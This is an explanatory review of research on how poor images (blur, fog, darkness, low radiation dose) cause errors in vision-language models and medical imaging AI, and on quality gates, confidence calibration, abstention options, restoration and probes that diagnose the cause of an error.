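# Whether AI systems can explain their failures and whether users can adapt to them

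## How poor inputs cause AI errors, and what explaining and adapting mean

AI systems that interpret images make more mistakes when the image is poor, for example because the camera moved, the room was dark, a hand covered the label or a patient shifted during a scan. An environmental error is a mistake that such conditions cause, as opposed to one the system would also make on a perfect image. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, a blurred photograph of a white food tin from a collection of pictures taken by blind people. Sighted annotators had identified the tin as Great Value light red kidney beans. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named it correctly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash described Dole sliced strawberries in syrup. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B got the brand right but called the contents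 tomato soup, and Molmo 72B, from the Allen Institute for AI, described turkey chili from another brand. None of the captions indicates a problem with the picture, partly because the researchers' prompt told the models not to mention blur.

### From the lens to the wrong answer

A poor photograph loses detail before it reaches the model. Blur spreads the light from each point of the label over neighbouring points, so the thin strokes of small print run together while large shapes and colours remain recognisable. The blurred tin apparently still showed a white label with a reddish picture, and strawberries, tomatoes and ground meat are all reasonable guesses from that. Garg and colleagues noticed that in other blurred photographs, the models could often still read a brand name in large letters but not the flavour or variety. Darkness and noise also destroy detail, and bad framing leaves it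 out of the picture.

The input then no longer resembles the pictures the model learned from. Garg and colleagues suspect that all four models learned from sharp images and never learned to handle blurred ones. The makers of most of these models do not publish their training data, so this remains a hypothesis, but it fits an older pattern. *CLEAR* (2026) recounts that earlier image classifiers were substantially less accurate on ImageNet-C, a test set that adds blur, noise, weather effects and digital distortion to photographs, and that several newer models that both read and generate images suffer comparable drops.

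How much accuracy falls depends on both the flaw in the image and the question. *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports scores for Phi-3-Vision, a small, older model, on MathVista, a test of math questions about pictures. Motion blur lowered the overall score from 45.2 to 32.5, while noise lowered it only to 42.0. With motion blur, the score on questions about charts and other figures fell from 57.6 to 27.9, but the score on geometry problems rose slightly. The fog scores match the clean scores to the decimal in every category, which suggests that the fog filter never ran or the scores were miscopied, rather than that fog had no effect.

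The last step turns missing detail into a false statement. To write a caption, the model computes a score *z* for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over all tokens j.

These probabilities add up to one whatever the picture contains. Some token ranks highest whether the picture is a sharp photograph or a grey smear, and the software writes that token or another near the top. A model can produce the words "I cannot tell", which is one form of abstention, but only if training has made those words probable for such a picture. Developers can also read the probabilities as confidence, the system's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. The formula does not guarantee calibration, a close match between that estimate and the actual rate of correct answers.

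Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, blurred the pictures of twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until no outline remained, and counted the answers that never changed. On RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects a picture contains, about half the answers never changed, compared with the one in 128 expected from coin-flipping. More than 90 per cent of these unchanged answers were correct. Once the picture stops informing the answer, the model falls back on what is usual, which is often right, so these results don't show that the model is robust to blur. A person with an unusual tin gets no warning that the model is answering from what is usual instead of from the picture.

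### Errors that a better picture would not fix

A wrong answer about a poor photograph can have causes other than image quality. Zhou and colleagues also tested models on clear pictures that had been edited, such as one of an ostrich with three legs, and asked for a count. Over 197 pairs of pictures, a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, counted correctly in 138 of the unedited versions and 6 of the edited ones. Using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal states, the researchers could recover the true count partway through the computation in about half of the cases where the model went on to give the usual number. Because the evidence was available and the model did not use it, this is an error of reasoning in a broad sense. An error of knowledge occurs when the model has not learned about the product in the photograph. Garg and colleagues expect more of these errors with goods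 from countries whose packaging rarely appears on English-language web pages, though they did not test this.

An experiment can separate the causes by keeping the model and the question the same and changing only the quality of the image, to see whether the answer becomes correct. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, did a version of this inside the models. They added blur, noise or darkness to clean pictures until the answers went wrong, then copied parts of the internal representation of the clean picture into the run on the degraded one. In four models, copying 12 to 23 well-chosen image tokens (the pieces into which a model divides a picture) achieved half the repair that copying all of them did. When tokens were copied in random order, it took four to fifteen times as many to reach the same level.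 So for these questions the models had the knowledge but lacked a fairly small part of the image. The degradation was synthetic, however, and real photographs tend to be bad in several ways at once.

### How large the effect is

Garg and colleagues used 1,859 real photographs from VizWiz, a public collection of pictures taken by blind photographers. The product was clearly visible in 729 of them. At least four of five crowdworkers had flagged a flaw in each of the other 1,130, mostly blur, bad framing or rotation. The researchers kept only pictures in which they could identify the product themselves, and counted a caption as correct only if it gave the product, brand and variety without a serious error.

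| Model | Clear photographs | Flawed photographs | One flaw | Several flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 74.9% | 82.8% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 71.7% | 78.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 44.1% | 55.7% | 36.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 36.1% | 48.3% | 27.8% |

Blur did the most harm overall. In the paper's regression, it cut the odds of a correct caption by 88 per cent. Odds are not probabilities, so the drop in accuracy is smaller. For GPT-4.1, fitted accuracy falls from about 97 per cent to about 82 per cent. The ranking of flaws differs by model. Rotation reduced Molmo's accuracy the most, and when it was the only flaw, Molmo captioned just 19 of 55 photographs correctly, compared with 49 for GPT-4.1.

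The study argues that unfamiliarity with the products cannot explain the drop, since the same models do well on clear pictures. A rough calculation supports this. GPT-4.1 failed on 1.5 per cent of the clear photographs. At that rate, it would have made about 17 errors on the flawed ones, but it made 284. The same calculation for Molmo gives about 149 expected errors against 722 actual ones, so perhaps a fifth of its failures would have happened anyway. The calculation assumes that the products in the two groups are equally difficult, but the photographs are not matched pairs of the same product. The study also leaves out photographs that sighted people could not read, which presumably makes the models' results look better. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and the exact percentages will not hold for their successors.

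*The Influence of Panoramic Radiograph Quality* (Issa, Hoogeveen and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect in dental X-rays. The study graded 424 panoramic radiographs, each showing both jaws, out of 68 points and counted the errors a commercial program made in detecting teeth. The program made at least one error on 117 of the images. The link between the total grade and the number of errors was real but weak. Spearman's rho, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.12. Squaring it shows that the grade accounts for about 1.4 per cent of the variation in the error ranking.

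Some individual items on the chart were more strongly correlated with errors. Images with a bite block, the piece of plastic that holds the head in position, had fewer errors (rho = −0.25). So did images without patient movement (−0.20), but only five of the 424 images showed any movement, and the authors advise caution. The number of visible teeth, which reflects the patient rather than the quality of the image, had the strongest correlation (−0.31). Contrast and ghost images had no detectable link with errors.

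The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies used different images and tasks. Garg and colleagues compared pictures with no flaw to pictures with an obvious one, while Issa and colleagues used a hospital's routine images from one machine and excluded those that neither the program nor a person could read. A tooth is also a large object in an expected place, whereas identifying the variety of a tin of beans depends on a few millimetres of print. The total quality grade included features that have little to do with finding teeth, such as the shadow of the spine. Poor quality matters when it removes the detail the answer depends on, and an overall quality score can miss that.

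### Whether AI needs better images than people do

The annotators could read the tin, but three of the four models could not. Dias, Barentsz and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about medicine. In *Prostate MRI quality improvement*, a consensus statement from a European working group of radiologists, they write that AI for cancer detection depends on high-quality images, often more than human readers do, because human readers can compensate with experience. They concede that research on how image quality affects diagnostic AI is still insufficient, so their claim is expert opinion that needs measurements to support it.

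*Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection* (Goelz, Laudani and colleagues, 2025) compares a commercial detection program with five neuroradiologists on 126 scans of an artificial head containing three aneurysms (bulges in a brain artery). The scans were made at 21 radiation doses and with two methods of computing the image. Lower doses produce noisier images. With the hospital's standard method, the program marked the two larger aneurysms every time at doses of 8 milligray and above, but detected one of them inconsistently at lower doses. The radiologists reported all three aneurysms as visible at every dose above 2 milligray. They saw the smallest, 2 millimetres across, in 95 per cent of readings, while the program marked it in 3 of the 126 scans. The program also had a quality gate, a check that rejects unsuitable inputs before analysis, and all 126 scans passed it.

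The comparison somewhat favours the radiologists, who only had to say whether each of three aneurysms was visible, while the program had to find them. All three were also smaller than 5 millimetres, the minimum size for which the American regulator had cleared the program. The study tested only one head and one product. With the older method of computing images, the program also faltered at 15 and 19 milligray, doses at which a radiologist would expect a better picture. Goelz and colleagues think it plausible that the program was trained on few such images. If so, it needs images similar to those it was trained on, which may not be the ones a radiologist would consider better.

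### Three things an explanation can explain

"Explanation" can refer to several things that a person who receives a wrong caption might want to know. One is how the system works in general. The app has learned from many captioned pictures and writes a likely description. Another is why it gave this particular answer. This kind of explanation points to details, such as the white label and the red picture, and can also take the form of a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the output. A third kind, a failure explanation, states why the system failed or is likely to fail. For the tin, the explanation might be that the label is blurred, and that the app is more reliable about the brand than the contents when labels are blurred.

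A system can explain its results without helping users adapt to its failures. The aneurysm program colours the part of a scan where it detects a possible aneurysm, which helps a radiologist check a positive result. It marks nothing when it misses an aneurysm, as on nine scans, all at the lowest doses, where it issued a negative report. A general account of neural networks would not have helped either. Radiologists needed to know that this program becomes unreliable below a certain dose.

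A failure explanation can also describe the picture correctly but give the wrong cause for the error. If a model was not trained on a brand, it will misname the tin even in a sharp photograph, so a user who is told "the image is blurred" would retake a blurred picture for nothing. A faithful explanation names what actually caused the output, and it can be tested as in the experiment above, by removing the supposed cause and seeing whether the answer changes.

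### Changing the input or changing one's reliance

Users who expect a failure can adapt by improving the input. They can retake a photograph, give a dental patient a bite block or raise the dose of a scan. Sometimes the input can't be improved. Dias and colleagues describe a man with two hip prostheses, which distort a prostate scan no matter how often it is repeated. Users can then only change how far they rely on the output, by checking it elsewhere or setting it aside. This requires an adequate mental model, which is the user's working beliefs about what the system does and when it fails. In particular, users need some idea of the error boundary, the line between the inputs the system gets right and those it gets wrong.

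Three proportions describe how well a user manages this:

- over-reliance = wrong answers that the user follows ÷ all wrong answers
- under-reliance = right answers that the user rejects ÷ all right answers
- recovery rate = wrong answers that the user overrules with a right one ÷ all wrong answers

The over-reliance and recovery rates may not add up to 100 per cent, because a user can reject a wrong answer and replace it with another wrong answer. Suppose a system captions 100 flawed photographs and gets 75 right, roughly GPT-4.1's rate. The user follows 20 of the 25 wrong captions, rejects the other 5, and finds the right product for 3 of those. Over-reliance is 80 per cent and the recovery rate is 12 per cent. The user also doubts 15 of the 75 right captions, so under-reliance is 20 per cent, and after asking other people, chooses the wrong product for 5 of them. The user ends up with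 73 correct answers, two fewer than if they had accepted every caption.

Distrust therefore helps only where errors are common enough. On clear photographs, GPT-4.1 was wrong 1.5 times in 100, so even flawless checking could raise accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points, while needless doubt would do about as much harm as before. On flawed photographs, flawless checking could add up to 25 points. Users who can tell the two kinds of photograph apart can reserve their distrust for the flawed ones.

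Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite conflicting evidence. Over-reliance is broader because it includes every wrong answer a user follows, even when the user had no other evidence. The people who took these photographs usually have none. In a survey of 86 blind and low-vision users that Garg and colleagues ran alongside their test, more than half said they rarely or never check a product caption with a sighted person. One respondent learned that a caption had named the wrong variety of lotion only when someone mentioned the white cast the lotion had left on their skin.

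## Whether the system notices that its input is poor

People who cannot check a caption themselves depend on the system to warn them. It can do so only if some measurable signal changes as the picture gets worse and the software acts on that signal. The signal can come from a quality gate, which measures the picture before the model runs, or from the confidence the model outputs with its answer. Developers can also give the model an explicit option to abstain and see when it does.

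### A gate in front of the model

*TrueImage* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that checks whether the photographs patients send to skin doctors before a video appointment are good enough to use. The program first finds the skin by the colour of each pixel, ignoring the edges of the picture because patients usually put the lesion in the middle. In 100 small patches of skin, it then measures how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, because blur makes these changes more gradual. It also measures the very dark and very bright areas in each patch, and compares the amount of skin and lesion with the rest of the picture. Four simple statistical classifiers turn these measurements into separate scores for overall quality, blur, bad lighting and bad framing.

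The program detected blur well, but poor lighting and framing only moderately well. Of the 362 labelled images used for training and testing, 179 were copies that the researchers had blurred or cropped. Most of the others came from a web search or from a clinic where a dermatologist took the photographs, so patients' own photographs could be harder to judge. Most of the images showed lighter skin.

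### What a threshold costs

The quality score becomes a gate only when someone picks a threshold. Vodrahalli and colleagues report two settings. A strict one rejects about 50 per cent of poor photographs and keeps about 80 per cent of good ones. A lenient one rejects about 10 per cent of poor photographs and keeps over 95 per cent of good ones. Suppose that patients send 1,000 photographs and that 38 per cent are poor, which gives 380 poor and 620 good ones. The number of retakes follows from two products:

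- useful retakes = poor photographs × share of poor photographs rejected
- needless retakes = good photographs × (1 − share of good photographs kept)

| Out of 1,000 photographs | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Useful retakes | 190 | 38 |
| Needless retakes | 124 | fewer than 31 |
| Poor photographs accepted | 190 | 342 |
| Poor share of accepted photographs | 28% | about 37% |

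The lenient setting asks few patients to retake a photograph, but the doctor still receives nine in ten of the poor ones. Moving to the strict setting adds 152 useful retakes and at least 93 needless ones. Whether that is worth it depends on how much time each mistake takes. A needless retake takes a patient a moment, while a poor photograph can use up the appointment because the doctor has to coach the patient through taking a better one.

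The balance also depends on how common poor photographs are. In an informal survey by Vodrahalli and colleagues, 29 of 37 dermatologists put the share at about one in five. At that rate, the strict setting would produce 100 useful retakes and 160 needless ones per 1,000 photographs. The two numbers would be equal if about 29 per cent of photographs were poor. A clinic therefore needs to know how many of its own patients' photographs are poor before it adopts another clinic's threshold. Rejection also helps only if someone can take a better picture. A second version of TrueImage and an eye-screening program in Thai clinics provided tests of this.

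A better threshold would not fix a gate that measures the wrong thing, such as the aneurysm program's, which let through even the noisiest scans. A gate like TrueImage also scores an image without taking the user's question into account. A blurred photograph of a tin may be clear enough to read the brand but not the variety, yet it gets the same score whichever one the user asks about.

### Confidence in simulated fog

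The model's own confidence could in principle do better, because it depends on the question as well as the picture. Researchers can read the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers (its internal confidence) or ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, compared both with accuracy as a scene disappears into fog. They added the fog to 1,000 everyday photographs, using a formula for how air dims distant objects:

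I = J·t + B·(1 − t), where t = exp(−3.912·z / V).

Here J is the light from an object, I is the light that reaches the camera, B is the brightness of the fog, z is the distance to the object and V is the visibility, both in metres. The share of light that gets through, t, falls to 2 per cent when the distance equals the visibility. At 13.8 metres, the typical distance in these scenes, about 42 per cent of the light gets through when the visibility is 62.5 metres and about 3 per cent when it is 15.6 metres. The researchers estimated the distances with another model, so the figures in metres are approximate.

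After adding the fog, they drew a red box around one object and asked the models to identify it from four options, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. They tested five small open models with 2 to 5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training): Qwen3-VL-2B, Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-2B, SmolVLM2-2.2B and Gemma-4-E2B. To save time, they tested Gemma on only the first 600 pictures and Qwen3-VL-4B on only the first 400.

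Qwen3-VL-2B identified 99 per cent of the objects in the clear photographs, 97 per cent at 62.5 metres of visibility, 74 per cent at 15.6 metres and 25 per cent at 3.9 metres. Its internal confidence fell only from 1.00 to 0.80 over the same range, and its stated confidence from 0.95 to 0.90. The table gives the results for all five models at 7.8 metres, where most answers were wrong. The last two columns show how often the models declined to answer when the researchers added a fifth option, worded in one of two ways.

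| Model | Correct | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Chose "too unclear" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 38% | 82% | 90% | 85% | 53% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 31% | 68% | 92% | 97% | 85% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 28% | 39% | none given | 100% | 99% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 36% | 82% | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 41% | 85% | 72% | 95% | 88% |

Only SmolVLM2's internal confidence fell along with its accuracy, although it was too low even on clear pictures. For the other four models, Fauzan and Surya calculate that internal confidence lags accuracy by at least a factor of 6.2 in visibility. They compare the visibility at which accuracy has fallen halfway to chance with the visibility at which confidence has done the same. Confidence never fell that far, so the factor is a minimum set by the thickest fog they tested. More fog would probably not have brought confidence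 down to the halfway mark of about 0.63, since Qwen3-VL-2B's internal confidence still averaged 0.82 when they replaced the photograph with a plain grey rectangle.

The internal signal is still useful in light fog. At a visibility of 62.5 metres, a randomly chosen right answer from Qwen3-VL-2B has higher internal confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 98 per cent of the time. This falls to 89 per cent at 15.6 metres and to 53 per cent, barely above chance, at 1.95 metres. A fixed confidence cut-off is therefore dangerous. Fauzan and Surya pooled the answers from scenes with visibility of 15.6 metres or less, including a second set with simulated clear water instead of fog. In this pool, only 45 per cent of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers with an internal confidence of 0.9 or more were correct.

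Asking two models to be more cautious did not solve the problem. On 300 of the pictures, the researchers told them to give a low confidence score if the image was too unclear to be sure. In the densest fog, Qwen3-VL-2B's stated confidence was 0.96 with this instruction and 0.90 without it, while its accuracy was 22 per cent.

Overconfidence on changed data is an old problem. A common correction divides every score by a constant T before converting the scores into probabilities:

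p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T).

A T above 1 evens out the probabilities, which lowers confidence. Developers choose T using a set of test pictures, so the correction suits pictures of that kind. Qwen3-VL-2B needs almost no correction on clear photographs but a large one in fog, so no single T fits both. Fauzan and Surya cite work from 2019 in which such corrections, made after training, fell short once the data changed.

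ImageNet-C, a standard robustness test, would have missed the failure. Its fog has five levels of severity, which the researchers roughly estimate, from the contrast left in each picture, to match visibilities of about 110 down to 55 metres. On all five levels, the models stayed within 5 percentage points of their accuracy on clear pictures. These accuracy figures alone show that the fog is too mild to test whether a model detects that fog has obscured its input.

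### Answers that survive the blur

Confidence probably stays high partly because the answer often does not depend on the lost detail. Averaged over all twelve benchmarks in the blur experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the share of answers that stayed the same through every blurring step was 32.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 28.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 48.1 per cent for LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B.

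LLaVA also lost the least accuracy, 12.4 percentage points compared with 22.8 and 28.4 for the two Qwen models. It would look the best of the three in an ordinary robustness test, but Zhou and colleagues caution that a small loss can mean a model makes little use of the picture. On RePOPE, where most of the surviving answers were right, accuracy over all questions still fell from 92.7 to 56.8 per cent at the strongest blur.

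Answers that stay the same as the image is blurred can also be wrong. When asked what some cows were eating, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "hay" at every level of blur, although the correct answer was grains. Its explanations shifted from describing the picture to citing the general association between cows and hay. A user who retakes a blurred photograph and gets the same answer might take this as confirmation, but the model may have given that answer for almost any picture.

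### An option to abstain

Fauzan and Surya gave the models an extra answer, alongside the picture and the question, that let them abstain. One version read "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" and the other "I don't know". On the identification task, the first version worked much better than confidence did. Four of the models chose it more often as the fog thickened, and their abstention rates reached the halfway point at about the same visibility as accuracy did, or slightly earlier.

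The researchers conclude that the option to abstain must name the reason if models are to choose it more often as their accuracy falls. Their data clearly support this for one model, Qwen3-VL-2B. At 7.8 metres it chose "too unclear" for 85 per cent of the questions and "I don't know" for 53 per cent. In the simulated water it never chose "I don't know" for more than 30 per cent, even after its accuracy had fallen to chance. The wording made a smaller difference for InternVL3.5-2B. Gemma-4-E2B and Qwen3-VL-4B abstained more as their accuracy fell, whichever wording was used. SmolVLM2 chose "too unclear" for 96 per cent of the clear photographs, so the option that names the reason is useless for that model and the generic one is better.

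An option to abstain, like a gate, loses some correct answers when pictures are only slightly bad. At a visibility of 31 metres, Qwen3-VL-4B was right 93 per cent of the time when it had to answer, but when it could abstain, it chose "too unclear" for 26 per cent of the questions. It would have got only 7 per cent of the questions wrong, so at least 19 per cent were questions it declined but would have got right. These figures are averages for each level of fog, so they do not show how well the model chose which questions to decline.

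The models declined far less often when Fauzan and Surya asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the object in the box was a bus. Half of these questions named the right object and half named a wrong one. At 7.8 metres, the four models that had been confident on clear pictures declined only 1 to 10 per cent of them. In the densest fog, Qwen3-VL-2B, InternVL3.5-2B and Gemma-4-E2B answered "no" to nearly all of them, with an internal confidence of 0.92 or more. The researchers read this "no" as a judgement that the object is not visible, but a user who asks whether a bus is coming would hear that there is no bus.

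So an option to abstain has to suit the model and the question, and developers need to test its wording on poor pictures as well as clear ones. Fauzan and Surya suggest that a separate check, which estimates visibility and blocks the question before it reaches the model if visibility is too low, might be cheaper and more reliable. They did not test this, and such a check would have the threshold problem described above.

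### A model that requests restoration

Abstention leaves the user without an answer. The model in *CLEAR* can instead have a poor picture restored. It is built from Bagel-7B, a model that can both read and generate images. It first writes an analysis of the picture. If it finds that important details are unreadable, it can produce a special restore command, which triggers the generation of a cleaner internal version. The model then uses this version alongside the original to answer.

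The model learned from its own failures when to request restoration. The researchers degraded training pictures in 16 ways and had the original Bagel answer questions about them. They wrote example responses that answered directly where Bagel had been right and requested restoration first where it had been wrong. A second stage of training mainly rewarded correct answers, with a smaller reward for restoring the picture before a correct answer and a penalty for skipping restoration before a wrong one. Unlike TrueImage, the model learned to judge a picture by whether the model could answer the question with it. But a wrong answer can also come from missing knowledge, and these labels don't separate that from poor evidence.

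The trained model requested restoration for 5.2 per cent of mildly degraded pictures, 12.2 per cent of moderately degraded ones and 36.4 per cent of severely degraded ones. On the severely degraded pictures, it averaged 65.26 over seven benchmarks, compared with 60.15 for the original Bagel. Its requests responded to image quality, unlike stated confidence in the fog study.

Only part of the higher score comes from handling bad pictures better. On the six benchmarks for which the paper gives both figures, the score rose by 3.4 points on clean pictures and by 5.4 points on severely degraded ones, so about two points are specific to degradation. In another experiment, replacing the restored picture with the degraded one while keeping the same steps had a similar effect, lowering the score from 64.96 to 62.06. Reasoning in words alone did not help, with a score of 60.02 on the seven benchmarks.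 Two commercial models from 2025, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored higher than the trained model on the same degraded pictures without a mechanism for restoring them.

Unlike asking the user for a better photograph, restoration can also add sharp detail that the original did not record. On a blurred food label, the restored letters could spell a likely product instead of the actual one. The higher benchmark scores show that restoration helps on average, but a user who sees only the final answer cannot tell whether it is based on the photograph or on generated detail.

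### Forecasts from larger and newer models

The vision-language models above are small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and their results may not carry over to the strongest current systems. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) came closer to those systems by testing 27 open models with up to 31 billion parameters and six proprietary models. The open models are from the Qwen, Gemma, InternVL, GLM, Mistral, MiMo and Idefics families. The proprietary ones are Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5-mini. The researchers did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, two of the strongest models of autumn 2026. In the main tests, they also turned step-by-step reasoning off or to its lowest level where they could, so the proprietary models were not tested at their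 full capability.

Kim and Moon asked a model to forecast its accuracy on a set of questions instead of stating its confidence in a single answer. They showed it three example questions with pictures at one level of degradation and asked what percentage of 100 such questions it would answer correctly. They repeated this with different examples and wordings and averaged nine replies. Then they gave the model real questions at each level and compared the forecast drop in accuracy with the actual drop. The questions involved reading text and chart values, finding small objects and recognising attributes such as colour. To test crowding, they used a counting task in which the number of objects rose from 1–3 to 21–50.

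Most open models overestimated the harm from blur and from blocked views, and all of them underestimated the harm from crowding:

| Condition | Open models tested | Forecast a clear fall | Forecast too large a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 25 | 24 | 23 |
| Occlusion (part of the picture covered) | 25 | 23 | 18 |
| More objects to count | 27 | 0 | 0 |

Many forecasts for blurred or covered pictures fell to zero, which is almost certainly too low for multiple-choice questions because guessing alone gets some of them right. For crowding, 22 of the 27 models forecast nearly the same accuracy for pictures with 21–50 objects as for those with 1–3. A crowded photograph can be sharp, so a model that reacts to visible blur gets no cue from it, and a gate that measures sharpness would accept it.

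Kim and Moon then compared each forecast with a simple alternative, the average drop of the other open models. Across blur, occlusion, noise and heavy compression combined, this average predicted the drop better than the model's own forecast for all 25 open models. The open models' forecasts were about 15 percentage points further from the actual drop than the average was. The gap was only 2 points for GPT-6.1 Terra and 3 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. These newer models therefore give much better forecasts, but someone with test results from other models could still predict the drop slightly better without asking them. The exception was counting, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 forecast its own drop much better than the average did, mainly because crowding hurt it far less than it hurt the open models.

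These forecasts seem to contradict the fog study, in which confidence was too high on bad pictures. But the two studies used different models and tasks, and they measured different things. A forecast covers a whole class of pictures that the model can recognise as blurred, while confidence applies to a single answer. The model can assign one answer a much higher probability than the others even when the picture contributes nothing. It could therefore forecast failure on blurred pictures in general and still answer a question about one of them with high confidence.

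The probabilities that models assign to their answers may still be useful if developers average them. Kim and Moon had models answer five questions of each kind, without telling them which answers were right, and took each model's mean probability. They then removed the difficulty that all models share and correlated what was left with each model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Across kinds of tasks, the mean probability had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.12 for the stated forecasts. For the loss of accuracy at lower resolution, which they could test in 16 open models, the figures were 0.23 and 0.13. These correlations are weak and apply only to kinds of questions and pictures. The averages could help a developer decide where a model needs a gate, but a user with a blurred photograph could not use them to judge whether a particular answer is wrong, or whether a low probability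 comes from the picture or from something the model never learned.

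## Whether the system can name the cause of an error

A system may detect that a photograph is poor without being able to tell what is wrong with it. It may also correctly name a flaw that did not cause its mistake. Most methods of naming causes show only that a flaw is present.

### Choosing from a list of flaws

The simplest method is a classifier that picks from a fixed list of reasons. TrueImage, the program that checks photographs for dermatologists, scores blur, lighting and framing separately, and its second version also uses a list of reasons. Users can easily act on these reasons because each can come with an instruction, such as to hold still or turn on a light. However, the classifier can't identify a flaw that its developers left off the list.

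Vision-language models can also name flaws in images, with mixed success. *DistortBench* (2026) tested 18 models on 27 kinds of distortion. On average, the models identified Gaussian blur, an even blur in all directions, 67.4 per cent of the time, but the traces left by noise-removal software only 26.2 per cent of the time. People scored 100 per cent and 83.3 per cent on these. People also identified every rotated picture, while some models scored above 80 per cent on rotation and others below 40. Scores on brightness distortions ranged from 19.4 per cent for the small Gemma3 4B to 59.2 per cent for Qwen3.5 27B, so an app built on a small model might miss that a room is dark. Correctly naming a flaw also does not show that the flaw caused a wrong answer.

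### Learning from the system's mistakes

Developers can mark a large set of a model's answers as right or wrong, then train a second model to predict the wrong ones from features of the input. If the second model is a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, its branches can describe in words the kinds of input on which errors are common, such as "dark photograph, small print". But a feature that correlates with errors may not cause them. Cameras use longer exposures in dark rooms, so dark photographs are often blurred too, and a branch could list darkness when blur caused the errors.

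Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) tried to get closer to causes in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* by running an experiment on each picture before training the second model. Their questions require a model both to recognise something and to know a fact about it. One picture showed Mukden Palace in Shenyang. A model placed it in Beijing and, when the researchers asked whether it was Mukden Palace, replied that it was the Forbidden City. Another picture showed a pale tussock moth, which is native to Asia and Europe. The model confirmed the species but gave its home as the east coast of North America, an error that a sharper photograph would not have prevented.

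The researchers tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They discarded every question that any of the four could answer from a blank white picture, which removed many questions that a model could answer by guessing what is usual. This left 4,863 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings from PopVQA, and 2,116 about plants and animals from iNaturalist.

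### How each error gets its label

Vo and colleagues first checked whether the model recognised the subject of the clear picture. To pass, the model had to answer "yes" to the correct name and "no" to three wrong names from the same category, such as those of other insects. A model that answered at random would pass one time in 16.

They then degraded the pictures that had passed. Each of four increasingly strong steps combined blur, noise, JPEG compression and a loss of resolution. From the first step to the fourth, the standard deviation of the blur rose from 2.5 to 5.5 and that of the noise from 25 to 60, while the JPEG quality setting fell from 60 to 25. To lower the resolution, the software shrank the picture to 75 per cent of its size in the first step and 40 per cent in the fourth, then enlarged it again. After each step, the researchers repeated the question with the correct name.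 They kept the first version in which the model no longer recognised the subject and labelled it a visual-evidence failure. Pictures that the model still recognised after the fourth step did not get this label.

The researchers asked the factual question about clear pictures that the model recognised. If the answer was wrong, they asked again with the name in the question, for example "What year was Tom Cruise born?" instead of "What year was this actor born?" The table gives the resulting labels and the range of each label's share across the four models.

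| Label | What the model did | PopVQA | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-evidence failure | Recognised the clear picture but not the degraded one | not counted | not counted |
| Unknown entity | Failed the recognition check on the clear picture | 9.2–22.7% | 6.4–26.4% |
| Unrecallable fact | Answered wrongly until the question gave the name | 14.4–21.0% | 13.0–21.3% |
| Unknown fact | Answered wrongly even with the name | 36.8–37.7% | 50.7–63.8% |
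| Success | Recognised the subject and answered correctly | at most 34.9% | at most 20.8% |

The researchers did not count visual-evidence failures because they had caused those failures themselves. Among the other failures, the most common cause was usually a fact the system didn't know. These shares come from clear pictures and difficult questions, so they don't show how often blurred photographs cause errors in ordinary use.

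The first two labels can apply even when the model answers the original question correctly. A model that mistakes Mukden Palace for the Forbidden City would still be right that the building is in China. Because every step combines four kinds of damage, the visual-evidence label can't distinguish blur from noise, so a user can learn from it that the picture caused the error but not what to change.

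### How well the cause can be predicted

For each decision, Vo and colleagues trained a probe to predict the label from the model's internal states before the model started its answer. They scored the probes by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a probe finds many of the cases it is meant to detect with few false alarms. A perfect score is 100, and random guessing scores roughly the percentage of all cases that are of that kind. The table averages results across the four models and compares the best probe with the model's confidence in its finished answer.

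| What the probe predicts | Best probe | Confidence | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model recognises the subject | 86.7 | 77.2 | 74.5 |
| Degraded picture or unknown entity | 97.0 | 33.2 | 31.4 |
| Whether the answer is right after recognition | 62.7 | 30.0 | 29.6 |
| Unknown or unrecallable fact | 53.5 | 47.9 | 49.8 |

The probe's score of 97.0 comes from the model's internal state at the last piece of the image. Confidence was almost useless for the same decision, so a user could not tell from low confidence whether to retake the photograph or ask about something else. The probe also worked fairly well on unfamiliar material, scoring 84.9 on the plants and animals after training only on PopVQA.

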